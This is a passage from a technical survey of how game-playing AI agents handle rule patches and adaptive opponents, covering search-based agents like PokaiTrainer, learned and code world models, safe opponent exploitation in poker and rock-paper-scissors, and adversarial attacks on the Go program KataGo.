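Suppose an attack deals between 85 and 100 damage, with all 16 whole numbers equally likely, and the target has 92 health. Nine of the 16 numbers are enough to knock it out, so the attack succeeds 56% of the time. A patch then lowers the damage by 10, so the attack deals at most 90 and can no longer knock out this target. A policy network that had learned to rely on the attack might keep choosing it until it was trained further, but a planner with an updated simulator would account for the change on its next turn. Similarly,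 a simulator that has the rules for every character can simulate any lineup of them.

### What still has to transfer

Most games are too long to simulate to the end, so the search stops after a few moves and a value network estimates how good the resulting positions are. That network learned from the old settings. Suppose the patch strengthens a character still in reserve, and the search looks two turns ahead. If the character doesn't enter play in that time, the simulated turns are the same as before the patch, and the value estimate still reflects the character's old strength.

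Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained an AlphaZero-style agent on 8 × 8 mazes with two walls, each with a gap, and then moved the gaps. The simulator contained the new walls, but the value network's outdated estimates still favoured routes through the old gaps. Bumping into a wall carries no penalty in these mazes, so only the discount factor lowers the value of a blocked route. If the network gives the blocked route a value of 0.9 and the detour 0.6, and the discount factor is 0.95, the search has to simulate eight bumps in a row before the detour looks better.

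Their solution makes the search go deeper. It always follows the route with the highest current estimate, keeps useful calculations from one move to the next, and never revisits a square within the same simulated route. Each change helped modestly, but together they made the agent nearly optimal even with little search. The mazes had no opponent or random events, though. In a competitive game, a search this narrow could miss a strong reply.

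Chess networks that play without search give some idea of how much a policy can adapt by itself. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reported a blitz rating of 2054 for one such network in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. The two ratings come from different pools of players, so the difference between them is only a rough measure.

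In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a larger network to imitate the chess program Stockfish. The network chose legal moves in 96% of Chess960 starting positions, so it had learned much of how the pieces move. Its choice was among Stockfish's top three moves in 52% of these positions, compared with 79% of ordinary test positions. In full games, it adapted somewhat but was weaker than programs that search.

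Search also needs the right goal. In the chess variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde because it is built to checkmate a king, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use a version with Horde's rules built in.

### How PokaiTrainer chooses its commands

*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) applies search to the Pokémon format that VGC-Bench also uses. The agent has to deal with simultaneous choices, hidden information, and chance, which affects most attacks.

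PokaiTrainer first works out what could happen after each pair of commands. Yu wrote an engine that follows every random result and returns its probability. An ordinary simulator draws one result at a time, so an agent would have to repeat the turn many times to estimate the probabilities. Yu's engine also groups different damage values into one state unless the difference matters. For the attack that deals 85 to 100 damage, it would need two branches, a knock-out (56%) and survival (44%). In random openings, a pair of commands had a median of nine distinct results, but one had 18,176. To save time, the agent drops branches with a probability below 2% and keeps at most eight, which together cover about 97% of the probability.

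Next, the agent forms beliefs about which four of the six creatures the opponent has picked and what their exact statistics are, since it can't see either. There are 15 possible picks, and at most six remain once the first two creatures appear. For each creature's statistics, the agent considers a few candidates, mostly from public teams. After every turn, the engine replays what happened under each candidate and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Suppose two candidates are equally likely, and the damage the agent observed has a probability of 4/16 under the first and 1/16 under the second. The first candidate's probability then rises from 50% to 80%.

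The agent then has to choose without knowing the opponent's command. This makes each turn a matrix game, a table with the agent's options as rows and the opponent's as columns. In the invented example below, the opponent's weakened creature can either protect itself or attack. The table gives the agent's chance of winning the battle.

| | Weakened creature protects itself | Weakened creature attacks |
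|---|---|---|
| Agent targets the weakened creature | 40% | 70% |
| Agent targets its partner | 60% | 50% |

If the agent always targets the weakened creature, the opponent can protect it every time and reduce the agent's chance of winning to 40%. If the agent targets it with probability p, its chance of winning is 0.6 − 0.2p against protection and 0.5 + 0.2p against an attack. These are equal at p = 0.25, which gives the agent a 55% chance of winning whatever the opponent does. The opponent's best strategy is to protect half the time.

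Suppose a patch weakens the agent's attack, and the 70% in the table falls to 60%. The solution changes to p = 1/3, with a 53% chance of winning. The agent should target the weakened creature more often, even though its attack is weaker, because the opponent now has less reason to protect that creature. The planner finds this solution once the table is correct.

PokaiTrainer solves much larger tables with the kind of regret minimisation described in the section on starting weights. It uses a separate table for each set of four creatures that the opponent may have picked. The opponent knows which table applies and can use a different strategy for each, but the agent needs one strategy that works well on average, given its beliefs about which table applies.

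The agent calculates each number in a table by simulating the turn and evaluating the results. It searches promising continuations further and evaluates the rest with a value network. It still relies heavily on this network because it typically looks two turns ahead, in battles that last five to 20 turns. The network, which has 5.4 million weights, also proposes commands. It was trained first to imitate players in 122,804 human battles, then through 32 rounds of self-play with search, using 663 public teams.

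### What search contributes

Without search, the network usually lost to a simple program that looks one turn ahead and evaluates positions with a hand-written formula. That program won 71% of its games against networks from various stages of training, and 60.5% against a policy that Yu trained with VGC-Bench's method of imitation followed by PPO.

Adding search helped a lot even before any self-play. The network trained only to imitate humans, combined with the final agent's search, won 70% of 256 games against the PPO policy. But further training still mattered, since the same combination won only 19.5% of games against the final agent.

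Another test gives more direct evidence that search supplies knowledge the network lacks. Yu built pairs of positions that differed in one fact that decided the winner, such as which creature moves first. The correct values in each pair differ by about 2 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), but for most of the project, the networks' values differed by at least 0.7 in no more than three of 123 pairs. With search, the same networks chose the right move in 11 to 14 of 14 hand-built positions, because the engine calculated the effect of speed or weather that the value estimate largely ignored.

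This works only if the search considers the right commands. Each player has about 100 possible pairs of commands for their two active creatures, so the network shortlists 16 for the opponent. On the ladder, the opponent's actual choice was on this list in 64% of the turns that Yu could check. An early version left out Protect, a common defensive move, on 48% of the turns when it was available. After a patch, a network could also leave out a move that had just become strong, and the search would never find that it was strong.

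The engine must also implement the rules correctly. In a first comparison with the standard online simulator, six of 500 turns did not match, which exposed four bugs. The engine doesn't support a rare ability called Illusion, so PokaiTrainer forfeits the occasional game against an opponent that has it.

Yu did not test the agent across a patch. The value network's existing errors suggest that a patch could be difficult to handle. The network is too optimistic early in battles, and further training did not fix this. An early network overestimated results by 0.28 on average in the first two turns of its own games, but by only 0.01 after turn seven. Search can correct a wrong estimate near the end of a battle by simulating the remaining turns, but it can't look far enough ahead to do this in the opening.

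### Results with familiar and unfamiliar teams

PokaiTrainer played two runs of 75 best-of-three sets on the public ladder of Pokémon Showdown, an online battle site. It won 89 sets and lost 61 against opponents whose ratings averaged about 1320. Its own rating mostly stayed between 1350 and 1400. It peaked at 1492, which briefly put it in the top 500.

In the second run, the agent took a median of 23 seconds per decision, compared with 2.7 seconds in the first. The slower version had won about 60% of its test games against the faster one, but on the ladder it won 45 sets and the faster version won 44. In a third run, Yu gave the agent teams that had done especially well in self-play, and it won 80 sets and lost 62. The agent's improvements against copies of itself therefore did not reliably carry over to human opponents.

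All these runs used teams from the public collection that had supplied the training teams. Yu later let people challenge the agent privately and choose a team for it to play. It won 39 of these 52 matches, which were a mix of single games and best-of-three sets. The challengers supplied 12 different teams, seven of which had a combination of six creatures not found in any training team. The agent won 18 of 31 challenge matches with Yu's own teams, so there is no sign that unfamiliar teams made it weaker.

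However, 39 wins to 13 is weaker evidence than it appears. The results don't separate the seven new combinations from the other five teams, and even a new combination can consist of familiar creatures. The 13 challengers chose to take part, their ratings are unknown, and two of them played 45 of the 83 challenge matches. One challenger played 72 games, almost all with teams they had supplied, and so probably accounts for more than half of the 123 games the agent played with supplied teams.

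That challenger may also have learned to beat the agent. After every game, the agent posted the probabilities it had given to its own commands and those it had estimated for the opponent's, which a regular opponent could study. The agent won 27 of their first 36 games and 21 of the last 36. But if its true win rate had stayed the same, a change at least this large in either direction would happen by chance about one time in six. Against the other frequent challenger, the agent's wins rose from 10 to 12 out of 17.

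### An opponent who knows the agent's strategy

To test whether solving for an equilibrium was worthwhile, Yu replaced that step with decoupled UCT, a search method in which each side favours commands that have worked well so far. This does not generally lead to an equilibrium. The two versions used the same network and were about evenly matched, with decoupled UCT winning 51.7% of the 2,048 games between them.

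Yu then tested both versions against an informed best response. At each turn, this opponent was given the creatures in play and in reserve on both sides, and the probability of each of the agent's commands, but not the command the agent chose. It chose the reply that did best in the agent's own tables. The opponent won 83.6% of games against the version with decoupled UCT and 49.6% against the equilibrium version.

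The equilibrium version was safe only when it chose commands at random with the calculated probabilities. When it always played the most likely command, the informed opponent won 77.7% of the time. In the invented example, that agent would always target the partner, and the opponent would always attack. On the ladder, PokaiTrainer used a compromise that favours the more likely commands. The informed opponent won 52.3% of the time against this compromise.

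The agent may still have weaknesses that the 49.6% result did not reveal. The informed opponent relied on the agent's tables, so it could not exploit errors in the value network or commands missing from the shortlist. It also chose its four creatures the same way the agent did. The exploiters in VGC-Bench, which beat nearly every agent, could learn from actual results and look for any weakness. Yu did not train such an opponent against PokaiTrainer.

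### World models that adapt from examples

PokaiTrainer depends on an engine that someone wrote and keeps up to date. Without one, an agent can learn a world model from what it observes. This is harder than learning a policy for one setting, because the model must predict the results of actions that the planner is only considering.

Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Adapt*, trained a world model that can infer changed rules from examples without updating its weights. Each example is an image, an action and the next image. The network uses attention to compare the current situation with the examples, then predicts the result of a new action. During training, the rules vary between environments, but the examples and the action whose result the network must predict always share the same rules, so it can improve its predictions by inferring those rules from the examples.

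In one test, the rules changed how an object moved on a grid with obstacles. One rule rotated every command, so "up" might move the object right, and another added wind. The network trained on single rules and then predicted movement under ten unseen pairs of rules. It predicted the correct position 31.6% of the time with no examples and 69.3% of the time with 256 examples from random actions.

In a separate set of runs, the researchers varied the examples but kept the test the same. A planner used the world model to steer the object towards a goal.

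| Examples supplied | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| 256 with the current rules | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| 256 with the current rules, on another map | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| One example repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| 256 with the wrong rules | 22.0% | 2.4% |

The examples improved prediction just as much when they came from another map, so the network was learning how things move rather than recognising places. But examples with the wrong rules made predictions worse than having no examples at all. An agent of this kind should therefore discard at least the old examples that a patch affects.

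A network can also reach a high average accuracy without learning the new rule. In another experiment, the unseen rule was a gate that blocks horizontal movement in certain rows. With 256 examples, overall accuracy rose from 66.8% to 87.3%. But in the 507 test cases where the gate should have stopped the object, about an eighth of the test, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 0.4% because the network predicted that the object would pass through. In the other cases, accuracy rose from about 69% to over 99%, so the network had learned the movement but not the new rule. A planner using this model would keep sending the object into closed gates.

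More training did not always produce better plans either. As Yan and colleagues used more computing power for training, the improvement in accuracy from examples stayed near its peak for the unseen pairs of rules, but the increase in goals reached fell from a peak of 45.9 percentage points to 26.6. These environments also had no opponents. A world model for a competitive game would have to predict opponents' choices or treat them as separate actions.

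### How often a model has to see a new rule

In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a world model learns individual rules in unfamiliar games. They used 20 puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose players must discover the rules and goals. They read the games' code to identify 69 recurring mechanics, such as a tile that rotates any object placed on it, and recorded which squares each one changed. Overall accuracy would have been a poor measure, because copying the previous image gets 98.8% of the squares right.

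Their model, WARC, has 35 million weights and was trained on recordings of other games. In a new game, it processes a recording of a human player, predicts each next image, and then updates its weights with 20 small training steps. The researchers considered a mechanic learned once the model's average accuracy on the squares the mechanic changed, counted from the mechanic's first occurrence, reached 70% and stayed there.

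WARC learned one in five mechanics within ten exposures, half within 36 and 62% within 100. It never learned 31% of them. If a patch adds a rule that takes effect once per match, 36 exposures take 36 matches, while a best-of-five series has at most five.

When the researchers froze the weights, 96% of the mechanics stayed below the threshold. That version receives only the last three images and actions, so it can't use earlier evidence. A version with a recurrent memory instead of weight updates failed on 86%. Fixed weights succeeded in *Scaling to Adapt*, but that network was trained specifically to use examples and faced new combinations of familiar rules. A version of WARC that updated its weights but had no earlier training failed on 76%, so WARC needed both experience with other games and updates in the new one.

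Onoda and colleagues then used WARC to guide a program that explores a game by trying new actions. The program preferred actions whose predicted results looked least like anything it had seen. Within 1,000 actions, it completed the first level in 46% of runs, compared with 30% without WARC. With a perfect world model, which correctly predicts what every action does, it completed the first level in 61% of runs. It still never completed a level in four of the 20 games, because it had no good way to work out the goal.

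### Writing the rules as code

A patch or a new game often comes with written rules. A language model can translate these into a program, called a code world model, which a planner uses as its simulator. According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), the program must give the legal actions, apply an action, identify whose turn it is, and return each player's observations and rewards. For games with hidden information, it must also generate possible histories that fit what a player has observed. If the code is correct, the planner can start searching immediately.

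Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five playthroughs with random moves, and had it write a Python program that simulates the game. They ran the program on the recorded moves and sent any errors back to the model for correction, until the program reproduced every move or the model had used up its 500 attempts. Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each. The researchers tested this method on ten games, including four they had invented so that the model could not have seen them in training.

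The table shows results for six of the games against two opponents. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, and the other was the same kind of search using the game's real code. Each pairing played 200 games, and the remaining games were draws.

| Game | Wins–losses against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Wins–losses against search with the real code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect four | 200–0 | 3 | 97–103 |
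| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 182–17 | 0 | 125–75 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 200–0 | 189 | 67–60 |
| Backgammon | 200–0 | 200 | 15–185 |
| Quadranto (new) | 166–26 | 16 | 17–10 |
| Hand of war (new) | 68–118 | 16 | 51–133 |

The agent succeeded most clearly in Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe, where the written program was as useful as the real code and Gemini rarely or never forfeited. In backgammon and generalised chess, nearly all the wins came from Gemini failing to make a legal move in time. Having the rules as code helps the agent avoid illegal moves, but these wins are weak evidence of the quality of its strategy.

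Lehrach and colleagues' agent lost 185 of 200 games of backgammon, even though its program was correct on 99.93% of test moves. They do not explain this result, which contradicts their statement that their agent and the one with the real code are similarly good in all five games without hidden information.

The method worked less well on games with hidden information. For Gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase, the program still got 22% of the recorded checks wrong after 500 attempts, and the agent forfeited 94% of its games against an opponent that searched with the game's real code. In Hand of war, the agent lost more often than it won, even against an opponent that chose moves at random. Newer models write better code than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025. A later section covers solvers that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself.

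### Programs that pass every check and still lose

A program can reproduce all the recorded moves and still lack an important rule. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, showed this with a small war game in which the side with more material wins if play reaches a move limit. This rule decided only 2.5% of games between random players, because those games usually ended another way before the limit, but about half of the games between competent players.

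A language model that was not given this rule wrote a program that passed every check on random games and was correct in over 98% of the positions the planner examined. Yet an agent missing the same rule scored 40.4% over 4,800 games against an agent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both agents had the full rules.

Random games expose a missing rule only if it comes up in at least one of them. If a rule affects a fraction r of random games, the chance that N games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. Multiplying this by the loss in score from not knowing the rule gives the expected harm:

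harm = loss × (1 − r)^N.

Lehrach and colleagues used five random games. With r = 0.025, that many games would miss the rule 88% of the time, and the expected harm would be about 8 percentage points. With 100 games, the chance of missing it falls to 8% and the expected harm to 0.7 points.

This calculation assumes that the language model corrects the program once an example reveals the error. But in Aguilar Martín's tests, two sizes of GPT-5.4 translated the rules they received and did not infer the missing one, even from many examples that showed it in action. For a patch, such a system would therefore benefit more from complete notes than from more recorded matches, and it could miss an undocumented change.

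Testing on skilled play is much more likely to reveal such errors. In a small game with hidden information, an agent lost every match because its program misjudged the hidden state in one rare but decisive situation. The program had passed 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games. When a competent planner with the correct rules played one of those games, the checks found four errors. After a patch, a studio could similarly test its program on matches between good players. An agent in an unfamiliar game has no such records at first, but it can compare the program's predictions with what happens in its own matches, where its planner already steers towards the positions that matter.

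## Adapting to an opponent who also adapts

An agent that models the rules perfectly still has to deal with its opponent. A hidden damage value stays the same for a whole series, but an opponent can change strategy between or during matches, and may look for the change that hurts the agent most.

### Equilibrium play and exploitation

An agent can be safe without adapting in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. An agent that follows an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game gets at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. The value is the average result when both sides play perfectly, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors.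 This guarantee does not extend to games with more players or with shared interests.

Safe play can miss easy points. The rock-heavy player from the first section chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each. Against this player, an even mix of the three moves earns nothing on average, while the best response, always playing paper, earns 0.25 points per round. But an opponent who notices the pattern can switch to scissors and win every round.

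The agent can also choose something in between. Suppose it plays paper with probability p and otherwise picks evenly among the three moves. It then gains 0.25p per round against the rock-heavy player and loses p per round if the opponent switches to scissors. Both numbers are proportional to p, so p sets the stakes without changing the odds. If the opponent plays scissors on purpose in a fraction q of rounds and follows the old habit in the others, the agent's average result is

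p[0.25(1 − q) − q],

which is positive only while q is below 20%.

A restricted response starts from the largest loss the agent is willing to risk, then looks for the most profitable strategy within that limit. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) defines the permitted strategies as

S(ρ) = {x : W(x) ≥ v − ρ}.

Here W(x) is the average result of strategy x against the opponent's best response, v is the result that the agent's starting strategy guarantees, and ρ is the safety budget. If the agent's model of the opponent is wrong, the agent may win less than the model predicted, but its expected loss stays within the budget.

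If the agent limits its worst-case average loss to 0.1 points per round, adding paper to the even mix earns it 0.025 points per round against the rock-heavy player. It can earn 0.05 under the same limit by choosing rock 33.3% of the time, paper 43.3% and scissors 23.3%. In this mix, the extra paper replaces only scissors, the worst move against someone who favours rock.

The budget applies to every round, so an opponent who always finds the best reply could still win 10 points over 100 rounds. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes a stricter approach by Ganzfried and Sandholm that never puts the value of the game at risk. It relies on gifts, which are mistakes that lose the opponent points even against an equilibrium strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has none, because the even mix earns zero against every opponent, so any attempt to exploit the rock-heavy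 player carries some risk. Suppose the game had a fourth move that always lost a point to the other three. An opponent who played it once would give the agent a point, and the agent could then play paper for one round, risking only that point.

The agent also needs enough evidence of a habit before trying to exploit it. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes an algorithm that plays an approximate equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds while recording the opponent's moves. If no clear weakness appears, the agent should probably keep playing the equilibrium. Over n rounds, an unbiased player chooses rock a third of the time on average, with a standard error of √(2/(9n)). The rock-heavy player's 50% is two standard errors above a third after 32 rounds. By then, an adaptive opponent may already have changed strategy.

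### Learning to recognise opponents from past matches

Counting an opponent's moves works well in rock-paper-scissors if their strategy stays the same. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains why counting is much harder when the opponent has private information. In poker, for example, a player who folds doesn't show their cards, so the agent can't tell whether they folded a weak hand or a fairly strong one.

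A network can instead learn how to respond to different behaviour by training on matches against many opponents. *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAO, which does this in three stages. First, an encoder learns to turn records of an opponent's play into an embedding. One part of the loss trains the embeddings to help predict the opponent's actions, and another makes embeddings of the same opponent more similar and those of different opponents less similar. Next, a transformer learns to predict the actions of a near-best response to each opponent, given fragments of that opponent's play. Finally, during matches, the weights stay fixed and TAO uses a window of the opponent's most recent matches, so evidence about an abandoned strategy eventually drops out.

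Jing and colleagues tested TAO in a small soccer game in which the opponent switched strategy every 50 matches without warning. TAO's average return was 0.51 against the five strategies in its training data and 0.55 against three held-out ones. A similar transformer that received examples only of the agent's own play scored 0.48 against the training strategies and 0.36 against the held-out ones. When the strategies were split differently between the two groups, TAO scored 0.43 and 0.65, and the other transformer 0.39 and 0.20. The held-out strategies were probably easier to beat, since TAO scored higher against them, but its lead over the other transformer suggests that observing the opponent helped.

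*Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OMIS, a later method from the same group that adds search. One transformer learns to choose the agent's actions, predict the opponent's actions and estimate the value of a position. Before each move, OMIS simulates a few steps after every legal action, using its predictions of the opponent's actions. It follows the search result only if the estimated value passes a threshold, because the predictions are not always reliable.

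The researchers trained OMIS on ten opponent strategies and tested it on ten others, in three games with different degrees of competition:

| Game | Correct predictions, training opponents | Correct predictions, held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Predator Prey (escape from three pursuers) | 60.4% | 46.4% |
| Level-Based Foraging (compete and cooperate for food) | 63.1% | 56.3% |
| Overcooked (cook together) | 79.8% | 64.4% |

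OMIS scored higher on average than the earlier methods in all three games despite these errors, and search improved its results.

Jing and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that OMIS without search treats an unfamiliar opponent as the most similar one from training. The best response to that training opponent may lose to the new one. Suppose an agent has trained against a rock-heavy player and a paper-heavy player, and then meets one who plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. By the measure in the proof, this player is equally similar to both. If the agent treats the new player as the rock-heavy one and plays paper, it loses 0.25 points per round on average. The guarantee for search does not remove this problem, because it applies to improvement against the opponent as OMIS models it.

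In both experiments, the opponents switched at random between fixed strategies. An opponent could try to deceive such an agent by playing rock often enough to be recognised as rock-heavy, then switching to scissors. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that OMIS might struggle against opponents that keep learning.

### Balancing safety and exploitation in poker

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) is designed to limit this danger by staying closer to equilibrium against opponents who offer less to exploit. The paper tests it in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, small enough for a computer to calculate the equilibrium and every best response. Its transformer receives the opponent's rates of folding, calling and raising in five kinds of situation, which become more accurate with every hand.

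Its policy learns from a mixture of two targets, the equilibrium strategy with weight λ and the best response to the current opponent with weight 1 − λ. For an opponent with exploitability ε, the weight is

λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40).

An opponent with an exploitability of 0.20 gets a λ of 0.175, and any opponent at 0.40 or above gets a λ of zero.

Caen and colleagues trained StratFormer against 50 opponents and tested it against 12 others and an equilibrium player. The table shows some of the results in big blinds per hand, a standard unit in poker. The gain is how much more StratFormer won than an equilibrium strategy did with the same cards.

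| Opponent | Exploitability | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 0 | −0.050 |
| Calls slightly too often | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Raises slightly too often | 0.46 | +0.173 |
| Calls far too often | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Plays too many hands aggressively | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Raises far too often | 1.26 | +0.821 |

The average gain over the 12 opponents was 0.106, but most of it came from the one who raised far too often. Without that opponent, the average falls to 0.041, which is less than StratFormer lost to the equilibrium player. The result against the player who called slightly too often shows that predicting an opponent is not enough. Caen and colleagues suggest that StratFormer bluffed too much against this player, who rarely folds.

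StratFormer's small loss to the equilibrium player is weak evidence for the paper's claim of near-equilibrium safety, because an equilibrium player does not try to exploit anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper breaks even on average against an opponent that picks each move equally often, yet loses every round to one that always plays scissors. Training a best response against StratFormer would be a better test. It is also unclear how well the agent would recognise a human's habits, because the 12 test opponents were variations on the equilibrium strategy, made in the same way as the training opponents.

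### Opponents who learn or follow the agent

An opponent model that relies on past play is always somewhat out of date if the opponent is learning. In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tried to anticipate the opponent's next change. Their agent uses a model of the game to simulate how the opponent might improve, then how the opponent might respond to the agent's own improvement, and so on. It gives more weight to the simulated strategies that best match the opponent's actual behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that has been playing paper could choose rock because it expects the opponent to switch to scissors. But an opponent who expected that could choose paper, and this reasoning has no natural stopping point.

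OMIS scored higher than this method in Jing and colleagues' tests, but the opponents there switched strategies at random, so an agent had little to anticipate.

An opponent model can also be useless against some strategies. Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, trained agents to infer an opponent's goal on maps they could only partly see. On one map, agents with an opponent model achieved at least 95% of the game's value against their training opponent, compared with 77% to 88% without one. The advantage carried over to an unfamiliar opponent that was also collecting resources. In well-trained scenarios, it vanished against an opponent that tracked the agent instead, since knowing which resource an opponent wants is then of little help.

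Larger models do not necessarily adapt better to an opponent who also adapts. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), language models played a hide-and-seek game against a program that models how its opponent learns. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights scored −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider, worse than the 3-billion-weight version, which scored −4.9 and −11.1. Training improved play against familiar opponents, but against GPT-5.4 a trained model scored 1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider.

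### Inferring a hidden team in Pokémon

In the older formats of competitive Pokémon, players see the opposing creatures and their moves only as the opponent uses them, so they have to work out both the opponent's team and strategy during the battle. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, trained agents to do this from memory. At each turn, the agent's input describes only the opposing creature in play. A transformer with up to 200 million weights reads the whole battle so far and chooses a move without any search.

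The training objective is an average over opponents' strategies, their teams and the agent's own teams. As in RL², the objective doesn't explicitly reward estimating the hidden team, but a good estimate helps the agent win more battles.

The researchers' platform, Metamon, trains agents on public records of more than 475,000 human battles. The records show only what a spectator saw, so a program first reconstructs what each player knew, using statistics on popular teams to fill in details that were never revealed. The agents imitate the recorded players but give more weight to decisions whose estimated value is above average.

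On the public ladder of Pokémon Showdown, the largest agent trained only on human battles had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, depending on the format. Adding millions of battles between agents to the training data raised this to 64% to 80%. The best agent reached the top 10% of active players and peaked at 31st in the oldest format.

Most of the added battles used deliberately unusual teams. Grigsby and colleagues worried that realistic teams would lead the agent to confuse human opponents with copies of itself. They tested this by training one agent further on battles with realistic teams against recent versions of itself. It became much better at beating itself, but its results against people did not improve consistently. Records of its battles suggested that it was choosing moves as if it faced its earlier self. The best agent instead trained on battles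 with unusual teams and a wider range of opponents, and on 50,000 new human battles.

The agents still made nonsensical moves in some long battles, especially when the opponent used a rare team or uncommon strategy. Their memory also covers only one battle, so they cannot use what they learned about an opponent in the first match of a best-of-three series. Grigsby and colleagues suggest adding earlier battles to the input.

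### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In Go, both players see the whole board, so a perfect player would need neither randomness nor a model of the opponent. This should make Go a good game for an agent that doesn't adapt. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but it only approximates perfect play and can make large errors in positions that rarely come up in self-play.

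In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs can easily beat the adversary.

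The attacking program's main strategy is the cyclic attack. It lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without computer help. Keeping a network secret therefore doesn't fully protect it, since an attacker can practise on a similar one.

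KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions with such rings. The retrained program reliably beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against this program and tried two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. This tested whether convolutions, which process small areas at a time, had caused the weakness. The table shows how often new adversaries won. Visits measure how much the defender searches before each move.

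| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
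| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Finding these weaknesses took much less computing power than training the programs. The adversary that gave away stones used 6% as much as its target, the newly trained one used less than 5%, and the last adversary in the series used 26%.

The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained adversary stopped improving at a 4% win rate against a defender with 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary won 97% of games against the undefended program with the same search. But the new attacks differed mainly in the shape of the ring and the stones inside it, and a person who understands the trick can handle all of them in much the same way. KataGo learned to handle the shapes it had practised without learning the general principle.

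The vision transformer also rules out convolutions as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to correct a misjudgement that both sides share. They did not test a program of similar strength trained in another way, so this remains a conjecture.

An agent's strength against its practice opponents is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against someone who studies it. In VGC-Bench, exploiters likewise beat nearly every agent. PokaiTrainer got equal results against an informed opponent, but that test covered only weaknesses that its own calculations could reveal. Training an agent against each successful attacker works against that attacker, but there may be too many variations to cover this way. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders.

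Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks more efficiently, so that a program can train against many more of them, or training it with a varied population of strategies. They also suggest updating the program while the attacker is still learning. All their adversaries had the advantage of facing a frozen program, which could lose in the same way thousands of times. A program that changed after each loss would be harder for an attacker to study, but the attacker could also try to influence what it learned.

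### Unfamiliar teammates

In cooperative games, the problem is that a partner may have learned different conventions, not that it is looking for weaknesses. Suppose two players each press one of two buttons and score a point if they choose the same one. Two copies of an agent can learn to always press the left button, while another pair, trained separately, may learn to always press the right. Each pair scores every time, but an agent from one pair never scores with an agent from the other.

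Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, depends heavily on such conventions. The players try to build sequences of cards in five colours, for a maximum score of 25. They can see everyone's cards except their own, and they use a limited supply of hints to tell a teammate which cards have a certain colour or number. A convention might be that a hint about a single card means "play it now".

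Changing the number of players creates another problem. Earlier agents received the game state as a long list of bits and had one output for every possible action, so adding a third player changed the input layout and required outputs for new actions, such as giving that player a hint. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) solves this by describing both the state and the actions in text. Its agent, R3D2, uses small language models to convert the state and each legal action into embeddings, then combines the two to estimate the action's value. It can evaluate "reveal blue to player 4" even if it has trained only in two-player games, because the text resembles that of a familiar action.

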